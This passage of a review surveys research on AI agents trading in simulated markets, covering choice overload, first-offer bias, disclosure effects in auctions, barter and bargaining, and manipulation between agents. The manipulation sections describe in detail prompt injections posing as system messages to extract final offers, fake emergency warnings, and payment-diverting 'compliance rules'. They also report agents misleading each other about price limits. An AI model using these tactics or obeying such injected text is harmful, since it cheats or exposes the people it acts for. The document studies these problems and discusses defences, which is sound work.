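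When the marketplace gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did better than a random choice among fully suitable businesses, so they must have compared prices at least some of the time. When the agents had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten, the proprietary models still did better than choosing by menu, either at random or by lowest price, but worse than when they were given the best matches.

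The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account on the company's website, gives the best possible total for consumer welfare as about 2,200.

| Model | 3 results | 100 results | Share of the best possible total with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 61% |
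| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 27% |

For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft's text gives 1,400 but its chart shows about 1,100. The chart's figure is consistent with the 44 per cent fall reported in the paper. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the test probably understates what it could do.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many results they received. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers still lost out. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter an agent's working memory and make the earliest proposals more likely to be poor.

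Most of the 97 additional results were businesses that could not satisfy the customer's request, because the researchers built about three businesses around each request and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's. They call the decline a paradox of choice, but the test mainly shows how badly irrelevant options distracted these models. In a real market, a longer list might also include better or cheaper businesses, which could offset some of the loss.

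### What it costs to accept the first proposal

In a separate test, the researchers recorded whether agents chose the first, second or third proposal they received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first in 93 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87 per cent and GPT-4o in every case. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. The order of search results mattered much less. Frontier models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list, although one small model favoured the last.

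The paper's abstract describes this first-proposal bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality". The figure is the ratio of how often agents chose the first proposal to how often they chose the third, so it does not measure how much quality an agent would give up for speed. If the proposals were as alike as the businesses in the search test, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The ratios are also imprecise because the samples were apparently small. The published shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each market. GPT-4.1's 4.5-fold ratio would then come from nine choices of the first proposal and two of the third.

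Accepting the first suitable proposal could reduce a customer's gain when prices differ. Suppose three restaurants can fully meet a request worth $48 to the customer, at prices of $20, $24 and $28, and their proposals arrive in random order. An agent that waits for all three and picks the lowest price pays $20, so its customer gains $28. An agent that accepts the first proposal pays $24 on average, so its customer gains an average of $24, or 14 per cent less.

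If each restaurant spends $10 to make the meal, the total gain is $38 whichever one gets the order. The $4 the customer loses goes to the restaurants. The total shrinks only if the hasty agent picks a restaurant that has higher costs or lacks something the customer needs.

The larger danger is that businesses that noticed agents favouring the first offer would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in better food or lower prices. If a meal cost $10 to make, a restaurant that always answered first and won 90 per cent of orders could charge $40 and make an average of $27 for each customer looking to order. A slower restaurant that charged $20 and won 5 per cent of orders would make 50 cents. Bansal and colleagues warn of this danger, but their experiment could not show it happening because the simulated businesses did not learn from experience.

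With ideal search, the best models appear to have been less hasty than an agent that always takes the first suitable proposal. Such an agent would do about as well as one that chose at random among suitable businesses, and the best models did better. They may have compared prices in conversation before any business sent a formal proposal.

### Have newer models stopped taking the first offer?

No one appears to have published a re-run of Magentic Marketplace on 2026 models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tests how sellers' marketing influences AI shopping agents, still found a strong bias towards the first option.

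A larger test suggests that bias from listing order is now mostly confined to small models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices among New York hotels, with each choice presented in both orders. Five small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, took the earlier-listed hotel in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, whatever its price. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave more weight to the hotels themselves, although at least one still picked the earlier-listed hotel about 81 per cent of the time.

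Kireyev's models saw all the hotels at once, whereas an agent in Magentic Marketplace has to decide whether to wait for proposals that have not arrived. The hotel test therefore shows that most newer models can compare options, but it does not test whether they would wait for more to arrive. The result also suggests that a marketplace could help by holding all proposals until a set time and delivering them together, which would remove the advantage of answering first.

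Even models that compare their options can differ greatly in what they buy. Given the same set of two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. The more expensive rooms were often better, so neither model was necessarily wrong, but Phi-4 Mini would be a poor choice for a traveller who cares mainly about price.

### When agents know each other's limits

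Agents can also lose gains by demanding too much. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) reports how this depends on what agents know about each other. The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model traded with copies of itself, and the researchers told every agent to pursue its own gain.

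Economic theory does not settle whether more information helps. Someone who decides alone can't lose from extra information, because they can ignore it. In a market, other traders also respond to what they learn, and everyone can end up worse off. But if traders know too little, they may miss deals that would benefit both sides.

The researchers compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level, it also received a coarse hint, such as how the other side ranked two goods. At the highest level, it knew the other side's exact figures.

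The worst results came from double auctions, in which buyers and sellers submit prices at the same time. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, and each agent named one price, without discussion or a second attempt. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was lower.

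An invented example shows how exact information can ruin such a market. The possible gain is $100, from two pairs worth $70 and $30.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid and asking price when agents know only the rankings | Bid and asking price when agents know the exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, lowest cost | $90 | $20 | $70 and $38: trade at $54 | $50 and $60: no trade |
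| Middle value, middle cost | $70 | $40 | $58 and $50: trade at $54 | $45 and $65: no trade |
| Lowest value, highest cost | $50 | $60 | $45 and $66: no trade | $40 and $70: no trade |

When agents see only rankings, the market achieves the full $100 of possible gain. When they see exact figures, sellers ask for more because they know how much buyers could pay, and buyers offer less because they know how little sellers could accept. The right buyers and sellers are still paired, but the buyers offer less than the sellers ask, so nobody gains anything.

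Neither side has made an obvious mistake. In the first pair alone, if the buyer knew that the seller would ask for $60, it should bid exactly $60, and if the seller knew that the buyer would bid $60, it should ask for exactly that. The same holds for every price from $20 to $90. With exact information, each agent knows how good a price it might get but not which price the other will choose, and they have no way to agree on one in this auction.

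The table gives the share of the possible gain that five of the models achieved.

| Model | Agents knew only the rankings | Agents knew the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, achieved less of the possible gain when agents knew the exact figures. For every model, the pairs that the auction formed could have produced more than 99 per cent of that gain, so almost all of the loss came from buyers offering less than sellers asked. When agents knew the figures, sellers running on every model asked higher prices relative to their costs, and buyers running on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered less relative to their values.

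Exact figures did the most harm when the possible gains were largest. When even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, nine models completed fewer trades with exact figures, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the same number. When that surplus was small, several models completed more trades with exact figures. A small surplus leaves agents little to bargain over, and exact figures show them where the price has to be.

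In a smaller test of four models, the researchers gave the exact figures to only one side, and that side took a larger share of the gains with every model. Each side therefore has a reason to find out the other's limits, although with most of these models the market produced smaller total gains when both sides knew them.

### Bargaining over one item

When the same models could reply to each other, exact information often led to more deals and a more unequal split of the gain. Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller exchange up to two, four or six messages about the price of one item. Each item was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller, so they lost a possible gain whenever they failed to agree.

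The researchers scored each result as

score = 4x(1 − x)

where x is the seller's share of the surplus. An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 94–6 split scores 0.23. An impasse scores 0. This is a measure of how evenly the two sides share the gain as much as of whether they achieve it.

With four messages, exact information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70 to 93 per cent, but the average score of its completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If impasses count as zero, the overall score fell from about 0.59 to 0.22. The information mainly changed how the gain was divided, so the lower score does not mean that the market produced less total gain.

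The side that made the first offer usually benefited. When the agents could exchange only two messages, one made an offer and the other accepted or refused it. GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information took 97 per cent of the surplus when they made that offer and 0.4 per cent when they received it. An agent that receives a final offer gains slightly by accepting almost anything, and these agents did accept. People in similar experiments often refuse very unequal offers, even when refusing leaves them worse off.

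The same greedy demand can prevent a trade in an auction but not in a negotiation, where one side sees the other's demand and can settle for a small gain instead of none. In an auction, both sides commit to their demands at once, so neither can give way.

Allowing more messages made the division of the surplus fairer for most models. With six messages instead of two, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals with exact information rose from 0.24 to 0.92, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's deals remained one-sided, with its sellers taking 99 per cent of the surplus when they went first and 17 per cent when the buyer did.

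### Barter between two agents

The third kind of market had no money. Each agent held several units of one good and one unit of another, and placed a higher value on the good the other agent had more of. The agents could exchange up to eight messages and swap any quantities they held.

Suppose A has three units of X to trade and B has three units of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55. B values X at 95 and Y at 5.

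| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three X for three Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| One X for three Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Swapping everything produces the largest total, but A does four times as well by giving up only one unit of X. If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it can tell that an equal swap would benefit both of them. If it knows the exact values, it can also tell that B would give up three units of Y for one unit of X. Some of the loss in this market comes from barter, because with money A could swap everything and ask for a payment, which would give it a larger share without reducing the total.

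When agents had exact values instead of rankings alone, the share of the possible gain they achieved fell from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2 to 88.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. It rose from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already found nearly all the possible gain from the rankings, so exact values could mainly help them claim more of it for themselves. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing good trades, and exact values helped them find better ones.

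The individual results support this explanation. In markets where B had more to gain from a one-sided trade, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 1.5 such counteroffers per negotiation with exact values and 0.63 with rankings. B's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the possible total and A's fell by 22.5 per cent.

Disclosing exact values to agents helped more as trades became more complicated. With ten goods, disclosure improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's result rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the possible gain. Conversation could partly replace disclosure. Extending the conversation from two to twelve messages increased GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by only 2.8 points when they knew everything.

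Erdogan and colleagues also gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which both agents had to accept. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible total, while agents who negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator differed from the negotiators in both its goal and its information, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from withholding exact values from the negotiators.

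These experiments used low reasoning effort, and each covered 6 to 90 markets that the researchers designed to bring out particular problems. The auction result still held when they paired four of the models with each other, as all six combinations achieved 5 to 15 percentage points less in auctions with exact figures. Unlike this auction, a real one that ran every day would let agents learn which prices succeed.

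### Free conversation, fixed protocols and matching rules

A marketplace can also change how agents are allowed to bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* compared free conversation with a protocol in which every offer and acceptance had to follow a set format. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they gain 400 points in total, which is the maximum. If they split both goods equally, they gain 300, or 75 per cent of that.

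In another version, a program checked each message and returned any that broke the rules. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and version. Each cell shows the deal rate and the share of the maximum achieved in completed deals.

| Model | Free conversation | Fixed protocol | Fixed protocol with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90%, 75.3% | 100%, 75.8% | 100%, 78.2% |
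| Llama 4 Scout | 93%, 76.1% | 100%, 83.5% | 100%, 82.8% |

In free conversation, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B both did little better than splitting everything in half. The protocol clearly improved Llama 4 Scout's deals, making them roughly as good as giving each agent two-thirds of the good it prefers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the differences in average gain are small enough to be due to chance, although its results varied less when the checks were used.

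The difference in deal rates is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B had apparently failed to agree and found that two had ended in agreement, which their software had missed because the agents did not use the expected wording. In free conversation, the agents were instructed only to find a division that both found acceptable, which may have encouraged an even split. Both models are small, and stronger ones may need less help from a protocol.

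Automatic checks can still catch mistakes by newer models. In the bargaining experiments of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off in 13 of 270 negotiations, and the software blocked every attempt. In 11 of those cases, the model had written an explanation that recommended rejecting the offer.

Some rules remove the reason to exaggerate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* also tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it should bid exactly what the item is worth to it. If three bidders value the item at 40, 65 and 90, the third should win, pay the seller 65 and gain 25.

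With both Llama models, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. This variation did not affect who won, but it could when the highest values are closer together. A bidder that bids above its own value also risks paying too much.

A market can also match participants centrally. In deferred acceptance, a method that economists developed for college admissions, one side makes offers and the other keeps the best one so far. No match is final until the offers stop, so an early offer has no advantage. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared several such methods with free negotiation in simulated job markets and school admissions. The central methods generally produced more efficient and more stable matches, where "more stable"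 means that fewer pairs would have preferred each other to the partners they got.

Central matching depends on agents reporting their preferences honestly. Hoshino and colleagues found that language models reported honestly much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But a matching method that always makes honesty the best strategy did not always produce more honest reports than one without that guarantee. This result and the Llama auctions suggest that a marketplace should test its rules on the models that will use them.

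### People and 2024 models in the same trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* measured people and AI agents against the same maximum possible gain. Each player in a group of three started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Over nine turns, one player at a time offered to swap chips of one colour for another, and players could not send messages.

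In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain and GPT-4o 62 per cent. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42 to 45 per cent. The Bayesian agents, which the researchers programmed for this game, reached 74 to 80 per cent.

People mostly offered as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, in some cases five for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. GPT-4o agents often gave up chips early and then could not take a better offer later, much like an agent in Magentic Marketplace that pays for the first proposal.

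High demands prevented many trades in the double auctions, but the Bayesian agents did well with them here. A refused offer used up only one of a player's turns, and the Bayesian agents accepted any offer that left them better off. In the auctions, every agent made a single demand and could not lower it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from May 2024. The researchers also tried two later small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. The rough equality between people and GPT-4o is probably out of date, since pairs of GPT-5 agents created more value than pairs of business students in *PieArena*.

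## How often agents manipulated each other successfully

Players in the chip-trading game could only make offers. An agent that can also write messages can lie, plead, threaten, or try to take control of the other agent. How well these tactics work depends heavily on the target. In Magentic Marketplace, the same hidden instructions drew almost no payments from one model but often drew all of them from another.

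| Type of manipulation | Example | What the target does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | A seller overstates its minimum price or sells an item it doesn't have | Believes a claim without checking it or allowing for the other side's interest |
| Emotional or social pressure | A buyer begs for a discount or insults the seller | Gives up money for a reason that has no bearing on its own gain |
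| Prompt injection | A message or product description contains text that looks like an order from the system | Obeys text that it should treat only as information |

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text, with only labels and training to help it tell them apart. A conventionally programmed negotiator doesn't have this weakness, but an opponent can still mislead it through offers. The 2026 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition encouraged its entrants to do this.

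### False claims about prices and goods

The simplest lie an agent can tell in bargaining is about its own price limit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents running on five recent models misled each other about their limits, and whether they gained anything by it. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Bargaining lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices.

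In some negotiations, one agent knew both agents' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range containing its opponent's. A judge model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts knowing both true limits. It rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is outright lying, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. It also rated the uninformed agent's credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

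| Model | Honesty: informed seller, informed buyer | Credulity: uninformed buyer, uninformed seller | Share of surplus: informed seller, informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 | 29%, 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 | 28%, 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 | 33%, 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 | 41%, 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 | 42%, 35% |

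The informed agents rarely lied outright, but they regularly misled their opponents. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The targets were slightly too trusting. Even so, the informed side got less than half the surplus with every model, whereas agents split it roughly evenly when both knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the informed agents making concessions towards the extreme offers of uninformed opponents.

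Misleading the other side may still have helped. The informed agents misled their opponents, and honest informed agents might have got even less, but the experiment had none for comparison. In *PieArena*, models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus, although that was only a correlation.

The result also differs from that of Erdogan and colleagues, whose better-informed agents took a larger share in auctions. Those agents each named a single price without seeing an opponent's opening offer, so an extreme opening offer could not move their prices towards it.

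Other research also suggests language models make poor use of what they know about an opponent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued in negotiations over several issues. The agents worked out those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve their results. They often conceded what the other side wanted without getting something they valued in return, and opening offers largely determined the final deals.

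When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to maximise their financial gain, the models got better deals and misled their opponents more. The trained cologne buyer described earlier also lied about its limit. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining, which favoured sellers and lowered the total gain. Every deal in this experiment produced the full surplus, so the total must have fallen because more negotiations ended without a deal.

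Agents also make false claims about goods. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents buy and sell for their principals. In a market of GPT-5.5 agents, a seller listed a vacuum cleaner it had never owned and accepted an offer of $150. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro market, a seller promised its only tablet to a second buyer. These sellers may have lost track of their stock without meaning to deceive, but a buyer who pays without checking loses the money either way. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run rival vending machines, they have also invented supplier quotes and broken agreements.

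### Begging and insults

The best-known evidence on emotional pressure comes from models that are now obsolete. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, and compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. To test emotional pressure, they had GPT-4 bargain against itself. One agent bargained normally. They told the other to fake desperation and beg, told it to be cunning and insulting, or gave it neither instruction. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

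In one game, the ordinary agent held $100, and the two agents had several rounds of offers to agree on how to divide it. If they failed, both got nothing. Without special instructions, the agent asking for money almost never got more than half. It did so far more often when it begged or used insults. Across the study, feigning desperation raised payoffs by up to about 20 per cent.

The insulting agent won 82 per cent of games in which one side got more than the other, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults. This is possible because the win rate excluded ties, and failed negotiations counted as ties. For example, an agent that got $70 in seven games out of ten, and nothing in the other three because negotiations failed, would have a win rate of 100 per cent but an average payoff of $49.

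In the MIT competition, the hostile agent called The Art of the Deal also lost many deals, which kept its earnings low. A small concession to an aggressive opponent can still be worth making if the opponent might walk away from an ordinary offer. The target errs when it concedes more than it needs to save the deal.

Pity appears to have less effect on newer models. In the cologne experiment, a seller's begging made little difference to GPT-5.4. Sadab and colleagues likewise found that appeals on behalf of one needy person raised no more money than appeals for a group. Neither study tested insults, and neither repeated the NegotiationArena games, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

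Bianchi and colleagues also found that an opponent's mistakes could lead a stronger model to bargain badly. In one game, GPT-4 offered an even split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the error twice, but ended up offering most of its money. In another, Claude 2.1 agreed to hand over $10 that it did not have. The researchers warned that an opponent could make such errors deliberately.

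### How Inject+Voss got its opponents' final offers

Inject+Voss, an agent in the MIT competition, combined prompt injection with a tactic from the negotiation author Chris Voss. It first asked for an offer on every term. It then sent a fixed message that asked the opponent to list its planned offers, up to its last and best, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. According to MIT Sloan, the message looked like an instruction from the system. If the opponent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the best offer on the list.

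If the opponent did not comply, Inject+Voss answered every offer by asking how it could possibly agree. It accepted an offer only after the opponent had repeated it five times in a row.

In a published chair sale, the buyer opened at $100. After the injected message, it listed its planned offers of $100, $110 and $120, and the seller, Inject+Voss, accepted $120. That was the store's price, so the seller gained the whole $80 surplus. An attacker can use a planned final offer far more easily than the preferences that Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents, because it only has to accept the offer.

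Pungas, who wrote the agent, works for Pactum, which sells automated negotiation software. *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* describes several other attempts at manipulation. Trying to convince opponents that they had already offered a good price failed, as did trying to trigger their safety training. Claiming to have lost the opponent's offers and asking for a reminder often worked, usually revealing something close to the opponent's limit. Another approach was to propose steadily worse terms while adding absurd gifts, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going.

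Pungas believes that models tend to stick to whatever they have disclosed, for the sake of consistency. If so, the target makes two mistakes, first revealing its final offer and then treating it as binding, although it could still refuse to pay that much.

The competition's set-up may have made the attack easier. Pungas says that the software passed an opponent's messages to each agent in the format normally used for user messages, with a label naming the speaker. Models learn to follow requests from users. The organisers had also told all the agents to pretend to know nothing about negotiation, which may have made them worse at judging what to keep secret. All the targets ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the attack's success is weak evidence about newer models.

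### Did the trick cost Inject+Voss the competition?

Pungas reports winning the prize for most value claimed. The first paper by Vaccaro and colleagues also ranks Pungas's agent first on that measure, but the final version ranks it second. The first paper places the agent in the bottom 4th percentile for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall position because the organisers ranked agents on satisfaction as well as earnings.

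The penalty for Inject+Voss depended largely on the scoring rules. It would have ranked at or near the top on earnings alone, which already took failed negotiations into account. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a dissatisfied opponent could not refuse to deal with it again or warn anyone else.

Inject+Voss may have received low ratings because many of its negotiations ended without a deal, rather than because opponents objected to the trick. Ratings in the competition depended mostly on whether the agents reached a deal, and Inject+Voss was very stubborn with opponents who kept their offers secret. It could have made up for the lost deals with excellent terms from opponents who fell for the trick, but the rankings do not show how often the trick worked.

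A company that expects to deal with the same suppliers again might care about their dissatisfaction. Someone selling a single chair might not.

### Five tactics in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal and colleagues tried several kinds of manipulation on the same models, which makes the tactics easier to compare. They placed false or manipulative text in the description that a business shows to customers' agents. They list six strategies, but one is a control in which the business describes itself honestly. The other five were:

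- fake awards and official certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- frightening claims about competitors, such as food poisoning
- a basic prompt injection, telling agents to choose this business
- a strong prompt injection, posing as an emergency warning that rival businesses were dangerous or under investigation

The first two tactics are false claims about the business, and the third also appeals to fear. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business. The table gives their figures as percentages.

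| Customer's model | Fake credentials, invented popularity or fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Typically under 1.0 payment (33%) | Typically under 1.0 payment (33%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Typically under 1.0 payment (33%) | 1.6 payments (53%) for the strong version among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments than with an honest description | Often all payments (100%) |
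| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially with fake credentials or popularity | Often all payments (100%) |
| Qwen3 4B | More payments, especially with fake credentials or popularity | Often all payments (100%) |
| Qwen3 14B | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

These shares include payments that the business would have won honestly. If three equally suitable restaurants competed without manipulation, each would receive an average of 1.0 payment, so a share below a third doesn't show that the manipulation worked. A tactic's effect is the difference between the share with the tactic and the share in the control.

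Bansal and colleagues write that the mean payment for Gemini 2.5 Flash was "dropping to 1.6", but they present this as a sign of vulnerability and say that manipulators typically received under 1.0. They most likely mean that payments to the manipulator rose to 1.6.

Prompt injection, which uses fake instructions, was the most damaging tactic. Models that fell for it often gave the manipulator everything, while false advertising only increased the manipulator's share. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored false advertising but was vulnerable to the strong prompt injection, so a model that resists one tactic may not resist the other.

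The test may be too easy for a model that ignores all credentials, because every award in it was fake. In a real market, a safety certificate or a long record of good reviews can be useful, and an agent that ignores them will sometimes choose a worse business. A harder test would mix true and false claims and let agents check them.

### Diverting the payment itself

An attacker may be able to take a buyer's money without winning the sale. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural weaknesses in three commercial platforms where agents buy services. In one attack, the description of a payment service includes a supposed compliance rule requiring the customer's agent to send the money to an account that belongs to the attacker. The transaction then goes through with valid signatures and normal-looking records.

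Several widely used commercial models followed the false rule. Others detected and refused it, including Anthropic's small and much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's size and age therefore don't reliably predict whether it will resist manipulation, although stronger models generally did better in Magentic Marketplace.

Signatures cannot prevent this kind of attack. Google's Agent Payments Protocol requires a cryptographically signed authorisation, called a mandate, for a purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes two ways around this protection. In the first, text in a product description changes how the agent ranks products before it signs anything, so the signature proves that the agent approved the purchase but not that the customer wanted it. In the second, a direct request causes the system to disclose another user's data while it retrieves payment credentials.

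### What defences achieve

The choice of model made the largest measured difference. In Bansal and colleagues' market, prompt injection often captured all of GPT-4o's payments and almost none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But choosing a resistant model protects only against attacks resembling those in the test, and a customer cannot choose which model the other side uses.

A program can also check each deal before the agent commits to it. In experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of 270 negotiations (4.8 per cent), and the software reduced that to zero. Those were the model's own mistakes, but the same check would stop a manipulated agent from exceeding its limit. It would not have stopped the buyer in the Inject+Voss example from paying $120 for a chair available elsewhere at $120.

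To prevent that loss, the agent has to keep its limit secret or not know it. Pungas recommends leaving the conversation to a language model while conventional software does the calculations and enforces the limits. If the software also chose each offer and the model saw only the current one, an opponent could not get the final offer from the model. Pungas gives no measurements for this design, which is close to what Pactum sells. The freight negotiators described earlier exchanged only prices, so opponents could not inject text.

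Shopping agents must read untrusted text, such as reviews. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes separating the model that reads such text from the one that can act on it. Only restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, can pass between them, so an instruction hidden in a review cannot reach the model that makes the purchase. A false rating still could, so this method is better suited to stopping injected instructions than false information.

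Inspection is the obvious defence when buying goods. When the tablet was sold twice in *BazaarBench*, the second buyer inspected before completing the purchase, and the benchmark counted the transaction as rejected. The buyer kept its money but spent time on a sale that could not go ahead.

Marketplaces can also punish lying. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 5,400 negotiations in which two copies of a model divided 100 tokens. After three rounds of discussion, each agent stated how much it valued the tokens, and the rules gave it

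tokens = 100 × own stated value / (own stated value + other's stated value)

If the true values are 10 and 100, honest statements give the agents about 9 and 91 tokens. The first agent can raise its share to 50 by claiming 100, whether or not the other believes it. The researchers counted any overstatement of more than 10 per cent as a lie and set the penalty for lying at 0, 80 or 250. The highest penalty was more than an agent could gain.

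Across the six models, the size of the penalty affected the rate of lying 2.2 times as strongly as the instructions did, even though the instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. Penalties clearly reduced lying by the five reasoning models but hardly affected Llama, the only model that did not reason before answering. A marketplace can impose such penalties only if it can find out the truth afterwards, and it is easier to find out whether a tablet is missing than what a buyer's private limit was.

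For most of these defences, no published study has yet compared how often manipulation succeeds in negotiations between agents with and without the defence. The best available evidence covers related problems, such as agents accepting deals by mistake or lying when lying is penalised.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies count different things, so they don't give a single figure for how often manipulation works. Suppose a hidden instruction in a product review produces these results in 100 purchases.

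| What the agent does | Purchases |
|---|---|
| Buys the product the customer wanted | 40 |
| Buys the attacker's product | 20 |
| Buys some other product | 25 |
| Buys nothing | 15 |

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of prompt injection on shopping agents, counts an attack as successful only if the agent buys the product the attacker promoted. By that rule, the success rate here is 20 per cent. The study of privilege separation counted any switch to a different item, because its attack was intended to keep the agent from buying the right product. By that rule, the rate here would be 45 per cent. The attack spoiled 60 out of 100 purchases for the customer.

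The privilege-separation study counted an attack on a given shopping request as successful if it worked in at least three of five trials. This rule makes weak attacks look weaker and strong attacks look stronger than a simple average would. An attack with a 30 per cent chance of working in each trial would pass the test for about 16 per cent of requests, while one with a 70 per cent chance would pass for about 84 per cent.

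An average success rate would also give equal weight to manipulations that cause different losses. A buyer tricked by Inject+Voss lost at most its share of an $80 surplus. A customer in Magentic Marketplace who paid a manipulative restaurant may have lost nothing, if the food was suitable and the price fair. Someone whose agent sends a payment to a thief's account loses all of it.

The targets also range from a 2023 version of GPT-4 to models released in 2026. Even tests of the same models by the same researchers can give different results. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models on each of five tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling, by how much the models manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, which is close to zero. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling a product. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing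 agent will lie, or fall for lies, therefore needs to test it on purchasing.

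## What happens when the same agents meet repeatedly

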